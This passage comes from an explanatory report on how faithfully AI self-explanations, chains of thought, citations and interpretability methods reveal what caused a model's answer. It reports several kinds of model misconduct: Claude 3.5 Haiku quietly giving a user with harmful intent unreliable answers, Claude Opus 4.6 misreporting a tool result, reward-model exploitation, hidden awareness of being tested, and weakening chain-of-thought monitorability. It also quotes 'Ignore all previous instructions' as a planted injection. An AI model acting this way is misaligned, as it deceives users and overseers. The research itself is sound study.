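GPT-5.1's ratings had less room to fall because they started at about 2. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect on every model and no effect on Claude Opus 4.5. When Szeider kept the soothing description but made the tool's response neutral, the ratings still fell by 1.29 points. Instructing the models to treat such language as cosmetic did not remove the effect in two of the four.

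Szeider leaves open whether the models misreported their state or accurately reported a state that the description had changed. Either way, a falling strain rating looked like progress when there was none, so someone supervising an agent should check its progress in the work itself. The experiment doesn't test whether models give the real reasons for an answer, so it shouldn't count as evidence about that.

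### What explanations still convey

The best evidence for self-explanations comes from the prediction tests by Mayne and colleagues. Explanations raised the predictor's accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which closed 11.0% to 36.5% of the gap to perfect accuracy. The conclusion was the same when they used the models' chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users.

Very small models explained themselves worst. All five predictors were wrong after reading 15.1% of Qwen3 0.6B's explanations, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Commercial models showed no clear trend above a modest size, and more reasoning effort helped little.

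Mayne and colleagues also looked for signs that the misleading explanations were hiding prejudice. When the task was to predict people's incomes, an explanation was about 1.4 times as likely to mislead if the altered record had a different level of education, and 1.25 times as likely if it had a different occupation. Changing the sex, race or age made no difference. The models seem to have had trouble describing complicated criteria, such as how education and occupation combine. That is a more innocent fault than concealment, but these tasks gave the models little reason to conceal anything.

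Another point in favor of chains of thought is that models rely on them more when the work is hard. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that the small open model Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly, put an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue.

| Questions | Accuracy without tampering | Planted errors that led to a wrong answer |
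|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions on many subjects (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The researchers planted wrong numbers in the school mathematics and wrong claims in the other questions, so the kind of error could have affected the comparison. To check this, they also planted wrong numbers in the multistep arithmetic from the hard set, and 64.5% of those led to a wrong answer. The difficulty of the task therefore mattered much more than the kind of error.

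An error in a chain of thought may fail to spread because the model ignored its own text, or because it read the text carefully and caught the mistake. A version of Qwen trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 let fewer errors through than Gemma did, apparently because it had learned to check its work. Jia and Mu used a language model to sort the results, but they couldn't separate the two causes reliably. The share of errors that didn't spread and were classed as ignored ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how they worded the model's instructions. A low rate of spreading errors is therefore poor evidence that a chain of thought has no effect on the answer.

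Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, reached a similar result without changing the text. They stopped small Qwen3 models after each step of a mathematics solution, had them continue from that point 50 times, and counted how often the models reached the original answer. They treated a step as important if it changed that rate by more than 10 percentage points. Solutions to hard competition problems almost always had at least one such step, while solutions to easier problems were less likely to have one.

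Important steps are difficult to identify by reading. In one geometry solution, the model twice paused to look for an error, in almost the same words. The first pause changed nothing, but the second found a wrong sign in the position of a point and raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models asked to pick out the important steps did better than a simple baseline but fell far short of the best performance the data allowed. A model trained for the task came close to that limit on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but stayed well below it on correct ones.

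The measure misses some important steps, though. If the model would write a step in nearly every continuation, adding it barely changes the probability of the answer, even when the answer depends on it. So the number of steps found to matter is a lower limit on how much of the text the model uses.

### How both bodies of evidence can be right

An explanation can be useful for predicting a model's answers and still omit a cause of some of them. Suppose a model judges 1,000 wells and always gives the laboratory's lead reading as its reason. The reading decides 970 of the answers, and the user's tone decides the other 30. Someone who predicts the answers from the stated reason will be right 970 times, but a hint test that counts only the 30 answers changed by tone will give the same explanations a score of zero because none of them mentions tone.

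Task difficulty accounts for more of the disagreement. A model must store the intermediate results of a long calculation somewhere, and the chain of thought is a convenient place. A hint requires no such storage, because the model can adopt the suggested answer in a single step and then write an argument that leads to it. The text is therefore more likely to show difficult reasoning than a motive or bias that affected the answer.

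This makes a chain of thought a reasonable place to look for where a long calculation went wrong, but poor evidence that nothing improper influenced the result. Many researchers have relied on it for more than it can support. Barez and colleagues reviewed 1,000 papers on chains of thought from mid-2024 to mid-2025 and found that 21.7% based a central claim on treating the text as an account of the model's real reasoning. Among the papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did so. These shares are approximate because GPT-4o sorted the papers from excerpts, but this practice is clearly common.

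### Training models to give their real reasons

A developer who wants faithful self-explanations can't write out model answers for the model to copy, because the right explanation depends on what caused that particular model's answer. She can measure the cause, however, and base a reward on the measurement. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, did this with two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B:

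1. Ask a question. For example, Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, so was Jordan being helpful or trying to take credit? The model says "helpful".
2. Insert a word or phrase and ask again. With "Jordan secretly stayed late", the model might switch to "take credit".
3. Check whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word.
4. Give a reward of 1 if the model mentioned a word that changed its answer, or left out a word that didn't. Otherwise give 0.

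The reward penalizes a model equally for omitting an insertion that influenced its answer and for mentioning one that didn't, so mentioning every insertion doesn't help. A model could still get the reward on every question by never letting an insertion change its answer and never mentioning one. Cheah and colleagues therefore judged the result by the correlation between influence and mention across many questions, which is zero if the model always mentions the insertion or never does.

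Training raised this correlation from near zero to as high as 0.664 on the kinds of question used in training and 0.691 on question sets the models hadn't seen. The skill carried over much less well to new kinds of influence. Training Llama on neutral inserted phrases made it somewhat better at disclosing the effect of a user's opinion, but training it on users' opinions didn't help it with neutral phrases. Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. The researchers can't yet explain the difference.

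This is a serious limit because models most need to disclose the influences that nobody thought to train on. A developer using this method should train on many kinds of influence and hold out at least one kind for testing.

An earlier stage of the same study suggests that models' explanations can leave out an influence even when the models have the information to report it. Cheah and colleagues first trained the models only to answer yes or no when asked whether a phrase had changed their decision. The models became fairly good at this, with correlations above 0.66, but their explanations didn't mention the phrases until the researchers rewarded them for doing so.

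Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built examples for the model to copy by measuring how much each word in a sentence affected the model's answer. They blanked out the words one at a time and noted which blank most reduced the probability of that answer. If the model had called "I hate waking up early" negative, the word might be "hate". They then trained the model to name that word, blank it out, or replace it so that the answer would change.

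An explanation passed if editing the sentence accordingly really did change the answer. These are the pass rates for Tulu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, when it judged whether short messages were positive or negative:

| Kind of explanation | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Name the most important word | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Blank out the most important word | 11.0% | 20.4% |
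| Change a word to reverse the answer | 30.3% | 59.5% |

Blanking out a single word often doesn't reverse an answer, so the rates for naming and blanking look low even after training. Blanking out the word that the measurement had picked reversed the answer in only 30.4% of cases, and the trained model wasn't far from that limit.

Most of the other settings improved too. One exception was a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where the 13B model got worse at changing a word to reverse its answer, falling from 24.3% to 19.2%. Training in one kind of explanation generally helped with the others, and one kind also carried over to new tasks. A model that had practiced naming single words did better when it could list several. The study is evidence that the skill can spread, but weaker evidence that it will spread to long answers, because it tested older models on sorting short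 texts.

Neither method requires the model to observe its own workings. It could earn the same reward by learning good general rules about which words tend to sway models like itself. This seems to be what happened when Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict the effects of edits. Explanations based on such rules can still be correct, but they are most likely to fail when a model behaves differently from similar models, for instance because someone has given it an unusual goal.

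### Harder problems without written working

The case for reading chains of thought depends on models needing to write them, and that need is shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. It rates difficulty by estimating how long a problem would take a strong competition student. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports the institute's December 2026 results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the hardest problems solved by previously tested models would take about 6 minutes.

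OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces models' ability to reason without written working partly to pretraining. Models that predict text better after pretraining are also better at this, and some changes to the network's design add to the effect. Since developers pursue better prediction for its own sake, the ability is likely to keep growing even if nobody aims for it.

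Jia and Mu found that the results on hard tasks depend on how difficult a task is for the particular model, and the models they studied had 7 to 9 billion weights. Models of that size may need to write out their reasoning to solve a problem that GPT-6 Astra can solve without doing so. An auditor who finds that one model needs a chain of thought for a certain task therefore can't assume that its successor does too.

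She can check by giving the new model the same questions with and without a chain of thought. If it gets 90 of 100 right with one and 35 without, most of the correct answers depend on the text, so reading it is worthwhile. If it gets 88 right without one, the model can answer most of the questions without the text but may still use it when it writes it. She would then have to show that it does, for example by planting errors in the text.

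When a model works out an answer without writing out its steps, a self-explanation is the only account it can give in words. So far, training has taught small models to say whether one inserted phrase changed the answer to a short question. To describe its unwritten solution to a competition problem, a model would have to report many steps in the right order, and a test of single phrases can't show whether it can do that.

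## Tracing an answer to its prompt, its sources and its training data

Somebody who doesn't trust a model's account of its reasons can instead examine the prompt, any documents that a search added to it, and the training data. The prompt is the easiest to test, because a tester can delete part of it and run the model again. Deleting a document from the training data would mean retraining the model, so researchers usually have to rely on weaker evidence there.

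### Removing parts of the prompt

The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes one part of the prompt and measures how much the probability of the original answer falls. If deleting a laboratory report lowers the probability of the answer "unsafe" from 95% to 15%, the answer depended on the report. Testing each sentence in a 1,000-sentence prompt this way takes 1,000 extra runs of the model.

Researchers developed several other methods for smaller models and shorter texts:

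- LIME (2016) deletes random sets of words and fits a simple formula to the results.
- Shapley values, which come from game theory, add the parts in every possible order and average how much each part changes the result when it joins.
- Integrated gradients (2017) turn a blank input gradually into the real one and add up how strongly the output responds to each word along the way.

These methods struggle with long prompts. Exact Shapley values for 98 sentences would require about 3 × 10^29 combinations, and *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) finds the calculation feasible only for a small number of documents. *Focus-LIME* (2026) removed the words that a method ranked highest and measured how much a model's answer changed. On long documents, the original LIME scored 0 for both GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. The score rose to about 0.5 when a cheaper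 model narrowed the text down beforehand.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapted LIME's approach to long prompts:

1. Split the documents in the prompt into parts, usually sentences.
2. Make random versions of the prompt, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
3. For each version, compute the probability p that the model gives to its original answer, or to one statement in it.
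4. Convert p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value.
5. Fit the formula: log-odds = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, where v is 1 for a sentence that stayed in and 0 for one that didn't.

Each weight w is the score of one sentence. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero, which suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 versions were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

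The scores can expose tampering. When the researchers hid an instruction such as "Ignore all previous instructions" in a document and the model obeyed, ContextCite ranked the instruction as the most influential part more than 95% of the time. The scores also help catch misreadings. A model was better at judging whether its own answers were right when it saw only the highest-scoring sentences than when it saw the whole text.

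Later methods need less computation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. A plain average of these weights is unreliable, so the paper's method, AT2, learns which of the model's many sets of attention weights predict the effect of removing text. Learning this takes about 64,000 runs, as many as ContextCite needs for 2,000 answers. After that, tracing an answer takes less than half as long as one run. AT2 therefore suits somebody who traces many answers from one model and has access to its internals. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out with smaller models and groups of sentences, which is faster but somewhat less accurate.

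*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of runs needn't grow with the length of the prompt. The method estimates every leave-one-out value to within a chosen error, and halving that error takes slightly more than twice as many runs. The proof assumes that the model is "stable", which roughly means that effects involving many parts at once are small. Each run takes more computation than an ordinary one, and the researchers tried the method only on a model with about one billion weights.

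### When two passages say the same thing

Suppose a user asks whether a well is safe and supplies three passages. Passage A is a laboratory report that shows lead above the legal limit, passage B is a newsletter that repeats the finding, and passage C says when the well was dug. The model answers "unsafe". These invented figures show how likely that answer is after various deletions:

| Passages in the prompt, with or without C | Probability of "unsafe" |
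|---|---|
| A and B | 95% |
| A only | 95% |
| B only | 95% |
| Neither A nor B | 15% |

Leave-one-out gives all three passages a score of zero. A tester would conclude that the model ignored the documents and answered from memory, even though the answer depends heavily on the lead reading. Estimating the leave-one-out values more accurately, as Liaw and colleagues do, would not help, because the true values are zero.

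Shapley values do better by averaging what A, B and C each add over all possible orders. A adds 80 percentage points in the half of the orders where it joins before B and nothing in the other half, so its average is 40 points. B also gets 40 and C gets 0.

ContextCite would also split the credit between A and B. Fitted to all the combinations without LASSO's adjustment, its formula gives each passage a weight of about 2.3, whereas either would get 4.7 if it were the only source of the reading. Because the formula adds up separate effects and these two passages can replace each other, it predicts a 36% chance of "unsafe" with both removed, when the real figure is 15%. A tester can catch this error by comparing the formula's predictions with the results of removals she didn't use to fit it.

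The opposite problem arises when two passages matter only together. If one gives the lead reading and another gives a local limit that the model hasn't learned, removing either could change the answer, and leave-one-out would give each full credit.

Repeated facts are common in real documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) checked questions about long reports, papers and slides, and found that 19.5% were about a fact that also appeared outside the place marked in the answer key. For financial reports, it was 14 of 26. They then gave four models pages that contained such copies. The models kept 76% to 94% of their right answers when the marked place was covered, but only 20% to 53% when every known copy was covered. Each model had only 25 to 32 suitable questions, but the effect was large in all four.

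Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on one of the models. When the fact had copies, the marked passage scored about a third of what it scored without them, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0.

The remedy is to remove all the copies together. Yuan and colleagues built a program that finds passages stating the same fact and covers them all. This had 78% of the effect of covering the copies found by hand, though the program missed nearly half of the pages with copies. No removal can show which copy the model read. If A and B both contain the lead reading, a tester can show that the answer depends on it, but not which passage supplied it.

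### Whether a citation is real, correct and used

Many chatbots search for documents, put the relevant passages into the prompt, and write an answer with a citation after each claim. Other systems write the answer first and look for supporting documents afterwards, so their citations can't show where the answer came from. A reader can ask three things about any citation:

- Does the source exist? Early chatbots without search often invented titles and links. Opening the link settles this.
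- Does the source support the claim? A person or another model has to read the passage.
- Did the model use the source? This requires an experiment, because a model that already knew the answer can cite a suitable passage that made no difference.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) treat a citation as a kind of self-explanation. They call it faithful only if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the claim, and the document helped cause the system to make the claim.

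The largest study of news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025), mainly concerns the first two questions. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, in 31% of answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem of any kind.

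In the full report by the EBU and BBC, 72% of Gemini's answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with below 25% for each of the other assistants. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the share of answers about BBC news with significant problems of any kind fell from 51% in a BBC study from February 2025 to 37% in the later study.

These figures describe the assistants of 2025, and broadcasters have an interest in how AI companies use their news. The EBU still relied on the results in July 2026, when it called for rules on AI-generated news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

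Automated tests of citations can mark good citations as wrong. Yuan and colleagues rescored the published outputs of 91 systems on a test that expects citations to particular passages. Of the citations counted as wrong, 11.4% pointed to another passage that contained the right fact. Counting these citations as correct moved one system from 20th place to 4th and another from 9th to 19th. Anyone comparing systems by citation accuracy should therefore check whether the answer key lists every passage that supports a claim.

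*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on whether models use the passages they cite. The researchers gave a small open model five passages per question and had it cite one for every sentence. Then they copied four words from its answer into a passage it hadn't cited and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

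The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding right answers did no better. The experiment could have missed differences smaller than about 7 percentage points.

The added words state part of the claim, so citing the altered passage has some basis. A citation that doesn't change may also be unfaithful, since the answer may have come from the model's training rather than the cited passage. The percentages are therefore only a rough guide to how often citations are unfaithful.

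Wallat and colleagues, who devised the test, reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. They used a much larger model and didn't check how often it would have cited the passage without the added words. When Khan and Bhuyan made this check in one version of the test, they found that the model cited the altered passage 79% to 90% of the time only because they had chosen passages it was already citing for another sentence.

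A more direct test is to delete the cited passage, along with any copies, and see whether the model still makes the claim. If it does, it didn't need the source. Methods that divide credit among sources don't always test this. *MaxShapley* (2025) uses a language model to judge how well each source supports the main points of an answer, and divides credit accordingly. That may be a fair way to reward publishers, but it doesn't measure which sources influenced the answer.

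### Matching an answer to the training data

When an answer comes from the model's memory, its causes lie in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds word-for-word matches between an answer and the model's full training data. It works for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. The largest model's data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

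1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the data. The tool keeps an alphabetical index of the text that follows every position in the data, so it can look up a phrase as one looks up a word in a dictionary.
2. Keep the longest and most unusual stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Rank the documents by how well they fit the question and the whole answer.

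Tracing an answer of typical length to its training data takes about 4.5 seconds. The main obstacle is that building the index requires the full training data, which most developers keep private.

Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer and may not support it. OLMo's statement that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair" matches several documents. As with the two passages about the well, deleting any one of them would probably not have changed the answer. The model may also have learned the fact from documents that word it differently, which an exact search can't find. A matching document can even say the opposite of the answer. For example, "Nobody should assume that the well is safe" contains the words "the well is safe."

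Small changes in wording can make the true source of a text harder to find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but it ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did on snippets longer than 15 tokens. Each changed name breaks a long match into short pieces that many other documents share.

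### Estimating a document's influence

Influence estimates try to measure causes. They ask how much less likely the answer would be if a certain document had been missing from training. Since nobody can retrain a large model for every document, the classic method approximates the result:

influence ≈ g(answer) · H⁻¹ · g(document)

Here g(document) is the direction in which training on the document pushes the model's weights, and g(answer) is the direction that would make the answer more likely. H describes how strongly the rest of the training data resists each change to the weights. If the two directions agree after correcting for H, the document probably made the answer more likely.

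For a model with billions of weights, H is far too large to compute, and every document needs its own g. Liu and colleagues chose exact matching because they consider this method unworkable for trillions of tokens. Faster versions, such as *TRAK* (2023), compress the directions into shorter lists of numbers.

Such estimates are also hard to check. *TRAK* tests them by training a model further on a set of short texts and picking out the facts that the model gets right only afterwards. The cause must lie somewhere in those texts. But the test counts a method as successful if it finds the texts that state the fact, and these aren't necessarily the ones that caused the model to learn it.

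According to Liaw and colleagues, influence estimates have accuracy guarantees in convex learning problems, a simpler class that doesn't include training a language model. A 2026 method by Gunn has a guarantee for more complicated models if they are stable, but it requires many new training runs, and halving the error takes about four times as many. That may be practical for a small model. For a leading model, an influence estimate is a reason to look at a document but doesn't prove that the document caused the answer.

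### When a justification is enough

Removal tests give evidence about what caused an answer, and influence estimates give weaker evidence. A citation or a text match can at most justify the answer, and only after somebody has read the document.

A justification is often enough for a user who can read the cited document herself, but it protects her only if she opens the document and the document is reliable. Reeves (2026) notes in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. An answer that cites a real article, reports it correctly and draws on it can still repeat propaganda. Reporters Without Borders found chatbots passing on content from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

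Citations also don't reveal omissions like those in the medical study by Wu and colleagues. A user could check every citation in an answer without noticing that it leaves out a test or treatment.

Finding hidden instructions like those that steered the physicians toward harmful decisions requires evidence of what caused the model's recommendation. The model could have given a genuine citation for every suggestion, because the literature on a difficult case usually offers some support for more than one option. An auditor with access to the whole prompt could remove each instruction in turn and check whether the recommendation changes. ContextCite's success with planted instructions suggests that this would work when one instruction is responsible. If several instructions push the same way, the auditor would have to remove them together, as with the two passages about the well.

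## Explanations drawn from a model's internal computation

Deleting a passage from the prompt can show that an answer depends on it, but researchers have to study the model's activations to learn how the model used the passage. They can split the activations into parts with recognizable meanings, have another model describe them in words, or build a model whose parts are readable from the start. These explanations sometimes contradict the model's own account of how it reached an answer. But some of these methods produce convincing explanations even for networks that have learned nothing, so findings need to be tested before anyone relies on them.

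### Splitting activations into features

A single number in an activation rarely has a meaning of its own. Models represent far more concepts than a layer has numbers, so they spread each concept over many numbers and use each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo this mixing. It approximates an activation h as a sum:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

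Each d is a fixed direction called a feature, the f in front of it is how strongly that feature is active at the moment, and b is a constant. Training makes this total as small as possible:

(distance between h and the approximation)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The second part penalizes using many features at once, so only a small fraction are active on any one token. Training doesn't specify what the features should mean. Researchers, or another language model, look at the passages where a feature is most active and give it a label such as "harm detection". The label is a guess based on examples, and the feature may also respond to other things.

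Features can help explain why training changed a model. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes an earlier experiment on models that had learned to give bad advice on one narrow topic and became malicious on unrelated ones. The researchers looked for the features whose activity had risen most and found that several concerned misaligned personas. Further tests linked these features causally to the malicious behavior.

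### Linking features into a graph of causes

A list of active features doesn't show how they led to the answer. An attribution graph links the words of the prompt, the features active on that prompt, and the possible next tokens. An arrow from feature A to feature B carries an estimate of how much A contributed to B:

contribution ≈ (activity of A) × (change in B for each unit of A)

If feature A has an activity of 4 and each unit of A raises feature B by 0.5, the arrow from A to B gets a weight of 2. Researchers then remove the weak arrows and group similar features until a person can follow the rest.

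Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used such a graph to show how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates the size of the sum. Another determines only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

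The answer is true, but the explanation isn't faithful. The model could learn the schoolbook explanation from people's writing, but it had to develop its own way of producing a sum in one go. The graph applies only to answers given immediately. If the model had written out the carrying steps before answering, those steps could have been a real cause of its answer.

The arrows are estimates, and the graph omits whatever the features failed to capture, so researchers test the graph by reducing or increasing a feature's activity partway through a run and letting the run continue. If the addition graph is right, suppressing the last-digit features should make the last digit wrong but leave the sum about the right size. Swapping in the features for 6 + 8 should produce a sum ending in 4.

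### Why a model gave a harmful user wrong answers

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) investigates a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku withheld information without refusing. The model correctly answered all 129 two-option questions that the researchers wrote. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, and the user got no warning that the answers had become unreliable.

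Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from one position in the text to another. A head computes a query at the current position and a key at each earlier position. The better a key matches the query, the more the head copies from that key's position. The match is a sum over pairs of features, one in the query and one in the key, so researchers can explain the match by finding which pairs raise or lower it.

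On an ordinary multiple-choice question, the query contains a feature for needing an answer, and the key at the right option contains a "correct answer" feature. This pair raises the match, and the head copies the letter of the right option. The researchers considered three ways in which harmful intent might disrupt this:

- The model might come to represent the wrong option as correct. In that case, the "correct answer" feature should be more active over the wrong option, but this happened in only 7% of cases.
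- The heads might still select the right option, with a later layer reversing the choice. In that case, the heads should still attend more to the right option, but they often attended more to the wrong one.
- Something might interfere with the heads themselves, and this is what the researchers found.

The interference came mainly from a query feature labeled "refuse and redirect". In other conversations, this feature is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. It lowered the match when paired with "harm detection" features in the keys, an effect 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. It had almost no effect when paired with the "correct answer" feature.

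Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer attention heads worked equally well. The narrower intervention is better evidence for the proposed mechanism because it doesn't change the feature's effects elsewhere in the model. A further control would be to suppress unrelated features of similar strength and check that accuracy stays low.

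The graph explains much of the behavior, but not all of it. In other tests, suppressing "harm detection" on the right option didn't reliably restore accuracy, although making the wrong option look more harmful raised accuracy to 81%. Anthropic also found that "refuse and redirect" interacts with the part of the activations that the features don't capture.

The model's answers under pressure contradicted what it represented as correct, so they were dishonest in the sense used for truth probes. But its accuracy of 48.1% is close to guessing, whereas a model that reliably chose the wrong option would score near zero. This fits interference better than a consistent strategy of misleading the user. The source of the behavior is unclear. The base model, before chatbot training, answered every question correctly even with the harmful statements.

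### Putting activations into words

Feature graphs are slow to read and take expertise. A natural language autoencoder produces ordinary sentences instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study:

- The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of it.
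- The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, and trains the reconstructor to bring it closer. The researchers measure success as

share explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

Always guessing the mean activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Untrained copies wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained them on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation. This training gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the reward training raised it to 0.6 to 0.8.

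The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model wrote in it. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. This is strong evidence because the training data confirmed the explanation independently.

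In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a calculation whose correct answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, although it had been instructed to report tool results accurately. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, with a feature for "ends in 91" from the model's own calculation outweighing one for "ends in 92" on the tool's output. The descriptions referred to deception only at the misreported answer, so the researchers don't think the model had planned to deceive.

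Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a harder test. Researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score AI answers, for example by putting chocolate into every recipe. An AI auditor had to discover the motive behind these habits without seeing the training data. It succeeded in only 12% to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder, and in less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. When auditors could search the pretraining documents that described the flaws, searching worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

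Results from the tool also suggest that models suspect they are being tested more often than their output shows. Anthropic reports signs of this suspicion in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, though the suspicion never appeared in the model's output. It also reports signs on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations.

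These percentages are useful for comparisons but aren't estimates of how often the model believed it was in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any of them showed awareness. On a blackmail test, this method found awareness less often than the model openly expressed it. The measure rose and fell as expected when they strengthened or weakened the model's internal representation of being tested. Making test prompts look more realistic also lowered it or left it unchanged.

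### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false description

Training rewards a description for helping the reconstructor rebuild the activation, whether or not the description is true. In one case, the model was reading a text about Korean historical records, and the description falsely stated that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a particular chronicle. The false mention could still help by pointing the reconstructor toward Korean history.

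Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction worsened. Deleting true claims worsened it most, but deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved, so a better reconstruction score doesn't mean a more accurate description.

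The verbalizer and reconstructor might also develop a private code, in which words don't mean what a reader would take them to mean. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so there was little sign of a code.

Claims about the model's thinking are much harder to check than claims about the text, which anyone can read. The verbalizer is itself a language model and may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Suppose an activation encodes an engineer's affair and a plan to shut the model down. The verbalizer might infer that the scene is a safety test, even if the model under study hadn't made that inference.

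An accurate description of an activation can show what it contains without showing what it causes. This may be one reason such tools didn't help predict the effects of edits in the experiments by Karvonen and colleagues. Researchers can test what an activation causes by editing its description. In one experiment, the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the instructions rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, rebuilt the activation from it and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often, but the original behavior was fragile and didn't appear in the public version of the model.

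Hao's *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a version that would describe what happens between two layers instead of the contents of one. For now, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for their themes, giving more weight to claims that recur over several tokens, and confirming findings by other methods. The verbalizer also writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is impractical to apply it to every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

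### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, produces single words instead of sentences. It estimates which words an activation in a middle layer makes the model more likely to write, either next or later. For the question "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?", a good lens should show "Texas" partway through the computation, although the model writes only "Austin".

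Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, give the formula. For a layer ℓ, the lens is a matrix

J = average over positions t of the sum, for all t′ ≥ t, of ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Each term measures how a small change to the activation at position t would change the final layer's activation at the same or a later position. The average runs over a large body of ordinary text. To read an activation h, researchers compute

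word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here W is the table the model uses to score possible next tokens, norm rescales the numbers as the model normally does, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Once researchers have J, a reading takes very little computation. A fixed matrix also has less room to introduce false content than a language model does. But J averages over many contexts, so it can be wrong about any one of them, and it can show only concepts that correspond to single tokens.

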